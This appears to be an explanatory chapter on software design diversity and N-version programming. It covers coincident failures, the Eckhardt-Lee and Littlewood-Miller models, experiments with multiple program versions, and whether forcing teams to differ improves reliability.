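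Compilers probably contributed little to the shared faults of 1986. Everyone at Virginia used one Pascal compiler and everyone at Irvine used another, but the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared at both universities. Neither compiler checked for the function that returned no value, so some individual mistakes did get through. All 27 programs also contained the same comparison function, which Knight and Leveson supplied so that trivial rounding differences would not be counted as failures. Its limited precision contributed to the cosine fault in some of the programs.

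Sharing code or stored data can create much stronger dependence than sharing a book. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a system for processing satellite catalogues in which two supposedly independent checks imported the same constants defining what each status code meant, so they could never disagree about a code. Separate teams can read a specification differently, but two programs that import the same wrong constant will always be wrong together, and their agreement is no evidence that the constant is right.

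### Testing that leaves the shared faults behind

Testing can also increase the proportion of shared faults, by removing the others. Bishop describes a reactor protection experiment at Karlsruhe in Germany, in which three teams wrote programs in three languages. The project found 104 faults, of which 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the other 92 faults but only 2 of these 12, so the share that came from the specification rose from about 12% to 56% (10 of the 18 that remained). Specification faults are not necessarily shared, but many were here. In ten cases, two of the three versions had the same fault.

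Testing can miss shared faults, probably because testers tend to share the programmers' misunderstandings, as Knight and Leveson suggested. For example, the final programs in the European reactor project had passed every test and were considered "perfect" until a later study compared them with newly corrected ones. The study found a fault that the original programs shared, which Bishop attributes to an incorrect acceptance test.

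The same filtering may partly explain why about half of Knight and Leveson's faults involved two or more programs. Their experiment cannot show how much of that share it explains, because nobody recorded the faults the programmers removed as they worked. The final acceptance test can't have filtered out many faults, since very few programs failed it. Any filtering must have happened mostly during debugging, on which the programmers reported spending an average of 27 hours each.

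Back-to-back testing filters out unshared mistakes most directly, because it cannot expose a mistake on inputs where all the versions agree. Knight's 1987 report criticises an earlier analysis on this ground, which assumed that two versions are always more likely to disagree than to fail identically. That assumption is reasonable when testing begins, but as testers correct the disagreements, identical failures make up a growing share of those that remain.

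Most shared faults can still be found this way, because their failure regions seldom match exactly. For example, one of the two versions that omitted the 180-degree case failed alone on 194 of its 231 failing cases, so comparing the two would expose its fault. Once its programmer had corrected it, comparison would expose the other version's fault on the 37 cases where that version failed. Only faults that make every version give the same wrong output on exactly the same inputs would survive any amount of comparison.

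### When correct versions disagree

A vote can also go wrong when none of the programs contains a fault. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that versions that make decisions by comparing numbers calculated with limited precision cannot be guaranteed to decide alike. Two sound methods of calculating the same quantity may round differently, and if the true value is close to a threshold, the results can fall on opposite sides of it.

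Suppose a simplified launch program must fire if two conditions hold. One pair of radar points, 8 units apart in one direction and 5 in the other, must be more than 9.43 apart. Another pair, separated by 7 and 4 units, must be more than 8.05 apart. The computer rounds every result to three significant digits. For each pair, Version 1 squares the two separations, adds the squares and takes the square root. Version 2 skips the square root to save time and compares the sum with the square of the limit. Version 3 divides the shorter separation by the longer, squares the result, adds 1, takes the square root and multiplies by the longer separation, which avoids very large intermediate numbers.

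| | First pair, limit 9.43 | Second pair, limit 8.05 | Fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 9.434, yes | 8.062, yes | Yes |
| Version 1 | 9.43, no | 8.06, yes | No |
| Version 2 | 89.0 against 88.9, yes | 65.0 against 64.8, yes | Yes |
| Version 3 | 9.44, yes | 8.05, no | No |

Versions 1 and 3 outvote version 2, and the system does not fire, although in exact arithmetic it should. All three methods are mathematically correct, and none is off by more than about 0.012. If the voter compared the pairs of answers instead of the final decision, it would find three different results and no majority. Carrying more digits makes such inputs rarer, but some will always be close enough to a threshold for the methods to disagree. Treating nearly equal numbers as equal only moves the point at which the answer changes.

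Voting on each output separately can be worse than finding no majority. Bishop uses railway signalling to show why a voter must choose a consistent set of outputs. In the example, a junction can safely take any two of three waiting trains. One version clears trains A and B, another A and C, and the third B and C. Each choice is safe, but each train has two votes out of three, so a voter that votes on each signal separately will clear all three.

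Rounding also raises a doubt about the 1986 results. ORA's engineers argued that Knight and Leveson may have counted some sound programs as faulty, because they treated any difference from a single reference program as a failure. Near a threshold, the reference program's calculation is only one of several acceptable ones. The cosine fault is open to this objection because it showed only in borderline cases, for which the specification gave no rule. But it accounted for only eight shared failures. Nearly nine-tenths of the 1,255 cases of coincident failure would have to be borderline disputes for the remaining number to be consistent with independence.

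The usual remedy is to make the versions vote on the calculated number before any of them compares it with the threshold, so that they all continue with the same value. This means prescribing the same intermediate steps for every team, which may make the designs more alike. Bishop advises using N-version programming where the problem does not arise or does no harm. Railway signalling, for example, works mostly with on/off values. A reactor near its limit can safely shut down or keep running, and a disagreement delays the shutdown only until conditions change a little more. In the launch problem, new radar data arrive continuously, so he expects a borderline disagreement to delay the launch by a few cycles.

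## Why independent work does not give independent failures

Every cause described so far makes some inputs more likely than others to get a wrong answer. A specification error causes wrong answers on the inputs it covers, and a forgotten special case causes them on that case. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proves that this unevenness alone makes separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even when the teams have no influence on each other.

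### A population of programs

The vote calculation treated the versions as fixed and only the next input as random. Eckhardt and Lee also treat each version as random, drawn from the population of all programs that teams might write from a given specification, some more likely than others. Nobody could list this population, but it represents the programs that would result if the same project were repeated many times with new programmers each time.

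For each input x, θ(x) is the chance that a program drawn from the population gives a wrong result on x. If a thousand teams wrote the February program and thirty of the programs returned 29 days for 2100, θ for that input would be about 0.03. Eckhardt and Lee call θ the intensity of coincident errors. Littlewood and colleagues call it the difficulty function, since an input that many teams get wrong is difficult in the ordinary sense. θ depends on how the teams work as well as on the problem, so a different programming language or test procedure would change it.

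The other ingredient is how often each input occurs in use. Nobody knows the next input, X, in advance, so θ(X) is a random quantity, small if the input is easy and large if it is hard. Its average over the inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs, is E[θ(X)], which is the failure probability p of a single version picked at random.

### Two versions on one input and on a random input

In this model, two teams work independently if the draw of one program has no effect on the draw of the other. Real projects can hardly guarantee this, since the coordinating team may, for example, send every team the same correction to the specification. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that even supporters of design diversity might regard such complete separation as an unattainable ideal.

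On any fixed input x, each of the two versions is wrong with probability θ(x). Because the versions are drawn independently, their failures on x are independent, and both are wrong with probability θ(x)².

The user of the system does not know which input will come next, so the probability that matters is the average of θ(X)² over all the inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = E[θ(X)]² + Var(θ(X)).

Var(θ(X)) is the variance of θ, which measures how far θ spreads around its average. The second equality rearranges the definition of variance. The first term, p², is the probability that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. A variance cannot be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least that often, and the excess equals the variance of the difficulty.

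Eckhardt and Lee compare running two independently written versions to tossing two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins under it. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but both are tossed under the same unknown condition, just as both versions receive the same unknown input.

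The excess arises because a failure is evidence about the input. Someone who sees version A fail learns nothing about the text of version B, which another team wrote. But they do learn that the input is probably one of the hard ones, and B has to deal with the same input. The chance that B has failed, given that A has, is therefore

p + Var(θ(X))/p.

If the observer already knew how hard the input was, A's failure would tell them nothing more about B.

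The versions fail independently only if the variance is zero, which means that θ has the same value on every input that can occur, ordinary or awkward. Anyone who uses the independence formula tacitly assumes this, because Eckhardt and Lee's formula reduces to it when θ(x) equals p for every input. Eckhardt and Lee think this is unreasonable to expect in most applications. If most inputs cause no failures and a few make some teams' versions fail, the failures cannot be independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written by language models also frequently fail on the same inputs.

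A low failure rate does not make versions independent either. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a version has a 5% chance of failing on each of ten inputs in a million and never fails on the rest, so it fails only once in two million inputs on average. If one version has failed, the chance that another has failed on the same input is 5%, which is 100,000 times what independence predicts. A voted system needs nine such versions to fail less than once in a billion inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's model, whereas three would be enough if the versions failed independently.

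The logical OR that Bishop found in the reactor programs also fits this model. θ is zero on inputs where the OR hides a mistake and above zero on the others, and this variation accounts for the extra coincident failures calculated earlier.

### Four programs and five inputs

Littlewood and colleagues work through an invented example small enough to check by hand. A system can receive only five inputs, and teams can write only four different programs, with the probabilities shown.

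| | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the input occurs | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| Program 1 (probability 0.1) | right | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| Program 2 (probability 0.2) | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Program 3 (probability 0.4) | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Program 4 (probability 0.3) | right | right | right | right | wrong |
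| Difficulty θ(x) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The difficulty of an input is the total probability of the programs that get it wrong. Programs 1, 2 and 3 are wrong on x4, so θ(x4) = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7.

For the failure probability of a single version, multiply each difficulty by how often the input occurs and add the results:

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.0058.

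For a pair, square the difficulties first:

0.001 × 0.01 + 0.004 × 0.36 + 0.0045 × 0.49 + 0.0005 × 0.09 = 0.0037.

If the versions failed independently, the pair would fail with probability 0.0058² = 0.0000336, which is about 110 times too low. A 1-out-of-2 system built from two of these programs fails about two-thirds as often as a single version, whereas with independent failures it would fail less than 1/170 as often.

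In this example, one version's failure is also strong evidence about which input it received. Less than 1% of inputs are x3 or x4, but once a version has failed, the probability is 41% that the input was x3 and 54% that it was x4. Most teams' versions fail on these inputs, so the probability that a second version has also failed rises from 0.58% to 64%.

### Voting with three versions or more

The same reasoning works for a vote among any odd number N of versions. On a fixed input x, the versions are wrong independently, each with probability θ(x), so the number of wrong versions follows a binomial distribution. The vote is lost if at least m = (N + 1)/2 of them are wrong. Averaging over the inputs gives the failure probability of the voted system:

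P(vote fails) = E[ the sum, for k from m to N, of C(N,k) × θ(X)^k × (1 − θ(X))^(N−k) ].

For three versions this comes to 3E[θ(X)²] − 2E[θ(X)³], which is 3p² − 2p³ with θ(X) in place of p, averaged after the powers are taken. The result depends on the average of θ³ as well as that of θ², so the variance alone no longer determines it. Eckhardt and Lee make a similar criticism of the UCLA group's 1980 model, which summarised the dependence in a single correlation figure. They doubt that one number is enough, because the chance of identical wrong outputs probably differs from input to input.

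On a particular input, a vote of three changes the chance of failure from θ to 3θ² − 2θ³, a reduction of

θ × (1 − θ) × (1 − 2θ).

This is positive when θ is below one half and negative when it is above, so voting reduces failures on inputs that most teams get right and increases them on inputs that most teams get wrong. The gain at θ = 0.4 equals the loss at θ = 0.6, which is 0.048. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting is at least as good as a single version, on average, if inputs with θ = ½ − d occur at least as often as inputs with θ = ½ + d for every distance d. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

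As N grows, the proportion of wrong versions on a given input settles down to θ(x), as the proportion of heads does in a long run of tosses. The vote then almost always succeeds where θ(x) is below one half and almost always fails where it is above. On inputs where θ(x) is exactly one half, it fails half the time. With a very large number of versions, the failure rate of the vote therefore tends to

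P(θ(X) > ½) + ½ × P(θ(X) = ½).

Adding versions cannot take the system below this limit.

How often versions fail together depends on the shape of the difficulty function θ. The table compares four invented cases, giving failures per million inputs. In each case, a single version fails on 120 inputs in a million on average, and θ is zero on all inputs not mentioned.

| Difficult inputs per million | 1 version | 3 | 5 | 9 | Limit |
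|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 with θ = 0.1 | 120 | 34 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,100 with θ = 0.1 and 10 with θ = 1 | 120 | 41 | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| 900 with θ = 0.1 and 50 with θ = 0.6 | 120 | 58 | 42 | 37 | 50 |
| 200 with θ = 0.6 | 120 | 130 | 137 | 147 | 200 |

Independence would predict 0.04 failures per million for three versions in all four cases.

In the first case, fewer than half the teams fail on any given input, so adding versions keeps reducing the system's failure probability toward zero, but far more slowly than if versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which θ never exceeds 0.1 and a single version fails on about 200 inputs in a million. Using five versions reduces that rate by a factor of about a hundred, whereas independent failures would reduce it by a factor of more than 100,000. To fail on less than one input in a billion, the system would need seventeen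 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

In the second case, every version fails on the same ten inputs in a million, as might happen if every team followed a specification containing an error. Adding versions cannot remove these failures, and going beyond nine versions brings almost no improvement.

In the third case, 60% of teams fail on each of a few hard inputs. The first extra versions help because they reduce failures on the easier inputs, but they also make the vote more likely to be wrong on the hard ones. Nine versions is best here, and adding more makes the system worse, though still better than a single version. In a similar example from Eckhardt and Lee, the best number is seven.

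In the last case, voting does harm from the start. Eckhardt and Lee thought such a population was perhaps highly unlikely, but the five-input example is one, because x3 and x4 cause most of its failures and defeat more than half the teams. A vote of three versions fails with probability 0.0063, compared with 0.0058 for one version, and the probability rises to 0.0085 with very many versions. When failures are independent, hardware engineers need only check that a component fails less than half the time to know that voting will help. That check is not enough for software, since the versions in this example fail on fewer than one input in 150 and voting still makes failure more likely.

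A 1-out-of-N system, such as a reactor's set of shutdown programs, instead fails only when every version fails, so its failure probability on input x is θ(x) raised to the power N. Adding a version never increases this probability. As N grows, the average over inputs falls toward the share of inputs on which every team fails, which is zero in the five-input example. This calculation leaves out needless shutdowns, which become more common with each program that can order one.

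The derivation applies equally to repeated answers from a language model, to answers that all rest on one wrong definition, and to juries. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 states that if voters choose between two options independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. With 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, reject the independence premise for the same reason that Eckhardt and Lee reject it for software. They describe a government that asks its economic advisers, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to confer. If the published figures misleadingly suggest that the banks are sound, most sensible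 economists will be wrong together. Their votes are independent only once the shared evidence and other common influences are held fixed. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that under this weaker premise large groups remain fallible but, given an assumption about how competent the voters are (see the last row of the table), still do better than small ones.

### The 1986 programs

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on the difficulty of real inputs, so they worked with invented difficulties. Knight and Leveson's million test cases provide such data. If k of the 27 versions fail on a case, k/27 is a rough estimate of its difficulty θ. At most eight versions failed together, which happened on two cases and suggests difficulties of about 0.3 at most. A majority of 27 is fourteen, so a vote among all the versions would not have failed on any of the million cases.

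We can also use the published counts to calculate how often two randomly chosen versions fail on the same case. If two versions fail on a case, 1 pair fails together, if three fail, 3 pairs do, and so on up to 28 pairs if eight fail. Adding these up over all the cases and dividing by the 351 possible pairs gives about 13 shared failures per million cases for an average pair. An average version failed about 702 times per million, so if failures were independent, a pair would share about 0.5 failures per million. When one version failed on a case, the chance that another also failed was about 1.8%, compared with 0.07% overall.

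Lee and Eckhardt (1987), in *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, estimated the failure rate of a vote by averaging over every possible group of versions. For three versions they got the 37 failures per million calculated earlier, and for five, seven and nine versions they got 9.6, 2.7 and 0.75. With seventeen or more, no possible group would have lost a vote on these cases, because a majority would be at least nine and no more than eight versions failed on the same case. This looks like the first row of the table, where each additional pair of versions removes most of the remaining failures. The NASA replication is consistent with this, since no more than eight of its twenty versions ever failed at once.

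These results support voting, but they are weak evidence about inputs that are both rare and very hard. A million cases without a failure give 95% confidence only that the vote of all 27 fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in a million. The comparison with the reference program also could not reveal a mistake that all 28 programs shared. This limit did not weaken the case against independence, but it matters here because the failure rate of a large vote cannot fall below the share of inputs that every program gets wrong.

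### Limits of the model

A new project cannot use the model to calculate its system's reliability. To estimate the difficulty of even one input, it would need many programs written separately for the same task, and a three-version project has only three. Even 27 would be too few for an input with θ = 0.02, because probably none of them would fail on it. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual for this reason.

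Littlewood and colleagues conclude that we can't assume two versions that each fail once in a thousand demands make a system that fails once in a million. Testers have to measure the system itself, which is slow. To be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, they must see it handle about 46,000 in a row without failing. For one in a million, they need about 4.6 million.

The formulas also describe averages over all the systems that a project might have produced, but the project gets only one of them. In the five-input example, the pair's average failure probability is 0.0037, but no actual pair fails with that probability. In 42% of cases, exactly one of the two teams writes program 4, and the versions never fail together. In another 46%, the two versions are wrong on exactly the same inputs, so the second one adds nothing. The remaining 12% combine program 1 with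 program 2 or 3 and fail with probability 0.0045.

Littlewood and colleagues give the corresponding formula for two versions that already exist. The probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus a covariance, which is positive if they tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. So a particular pair can fail together less often than independent versions would, as programs 3 and 4 do. Eckhardt and Lee point out that such a pair does not refute their theorem, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove a coin biased.

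An average can also understate how much a second version helps. Suppose the five-input project needs a system that fails no more than once in a thousand inputs. A single version meets the target only if the team happens to write program 4, which has a 30% chance. A pair meets it 51% of the time. Someone who must show that one particular system is good enough may care more about this increase than about the drop in the average from 0.0058 to 0.0037.

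You can't tell from the versions' average failure rate how much a vote will help, either. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) removed the worst of the 1986 versions one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The gain from a vote of three fell from 19 times to 7 times after four removals, then rose to 92 times after fifteen. In the NASA data, the gain ranged from 2 to 64 times across six sets of conditions, and the more reliable versions tended to gain less. Littlewood and his colleagues doubt that anyone could predict which way the gain will move in a given project.

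Two of the model's assumptions suit some systems better than others. Eckhardt and Lee count the system as failing whenever most versions are wrong, even if the wrong versions disagree, because they are considering critical systems with no safe fallback state. If their answers differ, a voter that picks the most common answer may still be right when more than half the versions are wrong. Eckhardt and Lee also assume that successive inputs are unrelated. Littlewood and colleagues find this reasonable for a reactor's protection system, which may wait months between demands. In a flight-control program, the inputs change only slightly from one moment to the next, so the average failure rate still holds but the failures may come in bursts.

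Eckhardt and Lee also draw every version from one population, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the others. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) models teams that use different methods, each with its own difficulty function, and shows that their versions could, in theory, fail together less often than independence predicts.

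## Making versions differ on purpose, and what the extra versions buy

A project can try to make different inputs hard for different teams by having them use, for example, different programming languages, algorithms or tools. Engineers call this forced diversity, and Littlewood and Miller's model shows when such versions would fail together less often than independent ones.

### Two methods with different hard inputs

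Suppose one team must use method A and another must use method B. Each method has its own population of possible programs and therefore its own difficulty function. θA(x) is the chance that a version written by method A is wrong on input x, and θB(x) is the same chance for method B. The teams still work without influencing each other, so on a fixed input x both versions are wrong with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over the inputs gives

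P(both fail) = E[θA(X) × θB(X)] = E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X)).

The product E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] is the probability that independence predicts. The covariance is the average, over the inputs, of the product of θA's and θB's deviations from their means. It is positive if the inputs that are hard for A's teams tend to be hard for B's teams too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B's teams. When the two methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which cannot be negative. When the methods differ, the covariance can be negative, so the two versions may fail together less often than independence predicts. Salako and Strigini (2013) note in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that the two versions never fail together if, on every input, at least one of the methods always produces a right answer.

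For example, suppose every team is right on 98% of inputs. Another 1% are borderline cases and the last 1% are unusually long. Of the teams using method A, 40% get the borderline inputs wrong and only 0.1% get the long ones wrong. For method B the figures are the other way round. Whichever method its team used, a version fails with probability

0.01 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00401.

A pair with one version of each kind fails with probability

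0.01 × 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.000008.

If the two versions failed independently, they would fail together with probability 0.00401², or 0.000016, so the covariance is about −0.000008. The table compares this case, in which 0.1% of teams get the other method's hard inputs wrong, with one in which 5% do.

| Failures per million inputs | 0.1% wrong on the other method's hard inputs | 5% wrong on them |
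|---|---|---|
| One version | 4,010 | 4,500 |
| Both of two versions written by the same method | 1,600 | 1,625 |
| Both of two versions written by different methods | 8 | 400 |
| Prediction from independence | 16 | 20 |

When failures are rare, it is difficult for two versions written by different methods to fail together less often than independence predicts, because most inputs are easy for both methods, which raises the covariance. In this example, the pair does so only if fewer than about one in 500 of each method's teams fail on the other method's hard inputs. If 5% do, the two versions fail together 20 times as often as independence predicts, but only a quarter as often as two versions written by the same method. The second comparison is the one that matters to a project deciding whether to force diversity.

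A short argument shows when mixing methods pays. The square of θA(x) − θB(x) cannot be negative, and averaging it over the inputs gives

E[θA(X) × θB(X)] ≤ ½ × (E[θA(X)²] + E[θB(X)²]).

On average, a mixed pair therefore fails no more often than the midpoint between an all-A pair and an all-B pair. Littlewood and Miller's condition for mixing is that the two unmixed pairs would be equally reliable, in which case the mixed pair is at least as good as either. If one method is clearly better, mixing can be less reliable than using two versions from that method. Suppose both methods struggle only with the same 1% of inputs, where an A version fails with probability θA = 0.1 and a B version with probability θB = 0.4. Two A versions fail together on 100 inputs in a million, a mixed pair on 400 and two B versions on 1,600.

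These results apply to a system that works if either version is right. Littlewood and Miller also found the best way to divide the available differences among the versions of some 1-out-of-N systems. For 2-out-of-3 voting, any simple rule they found depended on conditions nobody could check in practice.

### When separating the teams is sure to help

Real projects rarely separate teams as completely as both models assume. Some events, such as the choice of test cases or a change in the delivery date, affect every team and could have turned out differently. Salako and Strigini call these common influences. Shared schooling or textbooks need not count as common influences, because the models can treat a blind spot that all programmers share as a high value of θ on the inputs it affects.

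Common influences add another term to the formula:

P(both fail) = E[θA(X)] × E[θB(X)] + Cov(θA(X), θB(X)) + E[C(X)].

C(x) is the covariance between the two methods' difficulties on a single input x, taken over all the ways the influences might have turned out. If C(x) is positive and version A fails on x, the influences probably turned out badly for x, so version B, which was exposed to the same influences, is more likely to fail too.

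Giving each team its own test cases can make versions fail together less often without changing the reliability of either version. Suppose a randomly generated test set has a 50% chance of including input x. A team that tests x always corrects its version, and a team that does not has a 20% chance of being wrong on it. Each version is therefore wrong on x with probability 0.1, whether or not the teams share a set. If two teams share a set, both are wrong on x with probability 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. If each team has its own set, generated in the same way, that probability falls to 0.1² = 0.01.

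Salako and Strigini prove more generally that when two teams follow the same process, replacing a common influence with two separate ones drawn from the same distribution never makes the pair of versions less reliable on average. This is not guaranteed if the influence is simply dropped. For example, a project that abolished shared testing without replacing it would have worse versions.

If the teams follow different processes, separating them still helps whenever a shared influence pushes both in the same direction on every input. For example, a shorter delivery schedule presumably makes mistakes more likely for both teams. The project should keep an influence that helps one team on the inputs where it hinders the other. Suppose teams choose with equal probability between two algorithms, one that has a 20% chance of failing on input x and one that never fails on x. Two teams choosing independently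 both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the manager forbids them to choose the same algorithm, one of them is always right on x.

Salako and Strigini also show that the indifference condition still justifies mixing methods when the teams have common influences. All these results are about averages over the systems a project might produce, and they require everything else to stay the same, which is hard to arrange. For instance, buying one version ready-made would protect it from the project's deadline but also change its authors, tools and testing.

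### Thousands of programs for the same problem

Testing whether forced diversity works takes many programs for the same task, and the 27 versions from 1986 are too few to compare methods reliably. The University of Valladolid's UVa Online Judge has far more. Anyone can submit a program to this website for one of its roughly 1,500 problems, and the site marks it automatically. *The Effectiveness of Choice of Programming Language as a Diversity Seeking Decision* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2005) uses these programs to test whether writing versions in different languages makes them fail on different inputs.

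The three chosen problems each take a pair of whole numbers as input. In "3n+1", a sequence starts at a whole number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The program reports the length of the longest sequence for any starting number in a given range. In "Factovisors", the program determines whether one number divides the factorial of the other. In "Prime Time", it calculates the percentage of values of n² + n + 41 that are prime for n in a given range.

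| Problem | Authors using C | Authors using C++ | Authors using Pascal | Right at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 5,897 | 6,097 | 1,581 | 41% |
| Factovisors | 212 | 582 | 71 | 54% |
| Prime Time | 467 | 884 | 183 | 74% |

Van der Meulen and Revilla used only each programmer's first attempt. They ran every program on 2,500 inputs, or 3,240 for Prime Time, and took the most common behaviour as correct. A mistake that most programmers shared would therefore have counted as right, although the website's own marking makes this unlikely. To imitate better and better development, they removed the least reliable programs from each language's pool until the average failure rate reached a chosen level. They calculated how much less often a random pair failed together than a single program failed.

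When the average failure rate was above about 3%, pairs of programs failed almost independently and the choice of language made no difference. One likely reason is that between 13% and 22% of the first attempts were wrong on every input. A program that always fails raises the difficulty of all inputs equally, which increases the average failure rate p without adding to the variance in difficulty.

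As the versions' failure rate dropped below about 1%, the pairs fell further behind what independent failures would give. The gain from a second version levelled off at between 10 and 100 times, whereas independent versions with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would give a gain of 10,000 times. For two versions from the same pool, the gain is one divided by the chance that the second version has failed, given that the first has. On the plateau, when one version fails, there is therefore a 1% to 10% chance that the other has failed too, however good the versions are. The 1986 programs fit this pattern, with a chance of 1.8%.

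Pairs that combined Pascal with C or C++ almost always did at least as well as the others, and usually better. Combining C with C++ helped less, since the two languages are closely related. In the 3n+1 problem, van der Meulen and Revilla traced part of the advantage to loops that run a set number of times, which Pascal programmers got wrong much less often. For Factovisors, the gain was very large in the most reliable pools, because the few faulty Pascal programs left failed on different inputs from the faulty C and C++ programs. This is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller predicted, but it depends on a handful of programs, and van der Meulen and Revilla warn that their way of removing programs may have produced it.

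In the follow-up study, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, van der Meulen and Revilla (2008) examined faults and difficulty functions in detail using 36,123 programs written for a single problem, 3n+1, then checked their findings on 89,402 programs for 60 problems. Most of the findings held up, and a difference in language still helped, though its effect appeared to be small. Van der Meulen's thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), puts the average gain from a second version at around 100 times for reliable programs. He found that run-time checks, in which a program tests its own results for plausibility, gave a much lower and less consistent gain, because it is largely a matter of luck whether a check matches the mistakes programmers make.

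The programs are very different from flight-control software. They are small and mostly mathematical, their authors were self-selected, and the site reports that a program is wrong without showing which input it failed on. Some authors may also have copied from others. Van der Meulen and Revilla assume that people copy only correct programs, which would distort the absolute failure rates, so they rely on trends and comparisons between languages.

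Programming language may also be the wrong thing to vary. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, a report for the British nuclear industry, sort choices of what to vary by the mistakes they guard against: mistakes in overall structure or algorithm, coding mistakes, and defects in compilers and hardware. They report a general opinion that the serious threats come from requirements and algorithms, since good projects already defend well against coding slips. Requiring different algorithms will probably make the code differ too, whereas using different languages gives little protection against misunderstanding the problem. The choices that guard against high-level mistakes also tend to cost more and be harder to apply correctly.

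Littlewood and Strigini recommend separating the teams first, because human error is partly random and separation takes advantage of that. They could not rank the other choices by measured effect, because there are too many combinations to test and one that works on one project may not work on the next. Popov, Stankovic and Strigini (2012) found evidence for this in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'*, where they tested several such choices and their combinations on a large population of programs. Some combinations produced much larger gains than separation alone, but the gains varied a great deal from one problem to another, and adding more differences did not reliably add more protection.

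### Forced diversity as insurance

A manager who cannot predict which differences will help may still have a reason to force them. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) argue this in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, under the pessimistic assumption that any two faulty versions share at least some of their failures. Forcing diversity then does not make the faults different, but it can still help because the manager does not know in advance which method will produce more faulty programs.

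Suppose a version written by method A has a 1% chance of containing a fault, and one written by method B has a 10% chance. If the manager requires one version of each kind, both are faulty with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the teams choose for themselves, the probability that both versions are faulty depends on the teams' preferences. If each team chooses A half the time, each version is faulty with probability 0.055, and both are faulty with probability 0.003. The probability that both are faulty is 0.01 if both teams choose B and 0.0001 if both choose A.

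Leaving the choice to the teams is better only if they choose the better method often enough. Let k be the better method's chance of a faulty version divided by the worse method's. The teams must choose the better method with a probability above

1/(1 + √k).

With k = 0.1, as here, that is 76%. Managers who doubt that their teams' preferences are that well informed should therefore require the teams to differ. In this example, doing so raises the probability of a faulty pair by at most 0.0009 if the managers are wrong, and can avoid a rise of 0.009 if both teams would have chosen badly.

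Popov and colleagues illustrate this with 217 C programs and 29 Pascal programs for the Factovisors problem, all of which failed on at most 1% of inputs. Among pairs drawn without regard to language, 2.3% had at least one input on which both programs failed, against 1.6% of pairs with one program in each language. Mixed pairs did better because Pascal programs were faulty about half as often as C programs (10% against 21%), and every mixed pair included one. Their faults were not more varied. When both programs were faulty, they failed on entirely separate inputs in only 24% of mixed pairs, against 40% of freely drawn pairs. Two Pascal programs would probably have been better still, but only three Pascal programs were faulty, which is too few to be confident about any of this.

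The same authors reanalysed the 1986 data by pairing each of the nine Virginia programs with each of the eighteen from Irvine. The average mixed pair failed together on 10.9 of every million cases. The published counts imply about 14.7 for pairs from the same university, but most of those are Irvine pairs, and Irvine's programs were less reliable. The difference between the universities therefore cannot explain much of the reduction.

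Their analysis also shows that the benefit of a second version depends on the use. If each failure does modest harm, the relevant measure is the average number of failures, and a mixed pair had 64 times fewer than a single version. If a system must never fail, the relevant measure is the chance of at least one failure in its lifetime. A second version reduced that chance by a factor of 10 over 10,000 uses, but only by a factor of 3.5 over unlimited use, because 78% of single versions failed on some case and 22% of mixed pairs had some case on which both versions failed.

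The average also hides differences between pairs. Both programs were faulty in 90 of the 162 mixed pairs, and in 54 of these they never failed together. All the shared failures occurred in the other 36.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one

A project with money for three versions could instead spend it all on one. Littlewood and colleagues explain why the cost of extra versions is not proportional to their number. Each version needs its own coding and verification, although back-to-back testing can make verification cheaper. The project writes the requirements once, but must take more care to remove ambiguities that would make correct versions disagree. Extra teams also add coordination work and more chances for delay.

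Voting among three versions is worth the money only if it reduces failures more than spending the same amount on improving one version would. Les Hatton, a software consultant, argued that it does in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997). He accepted that versions do not fail independently, but concluded from data on existing systems that a vote among ordinary versions is more reliable than a single version written to the best current standard. He expected the advantage to grow as reliability targets rose.

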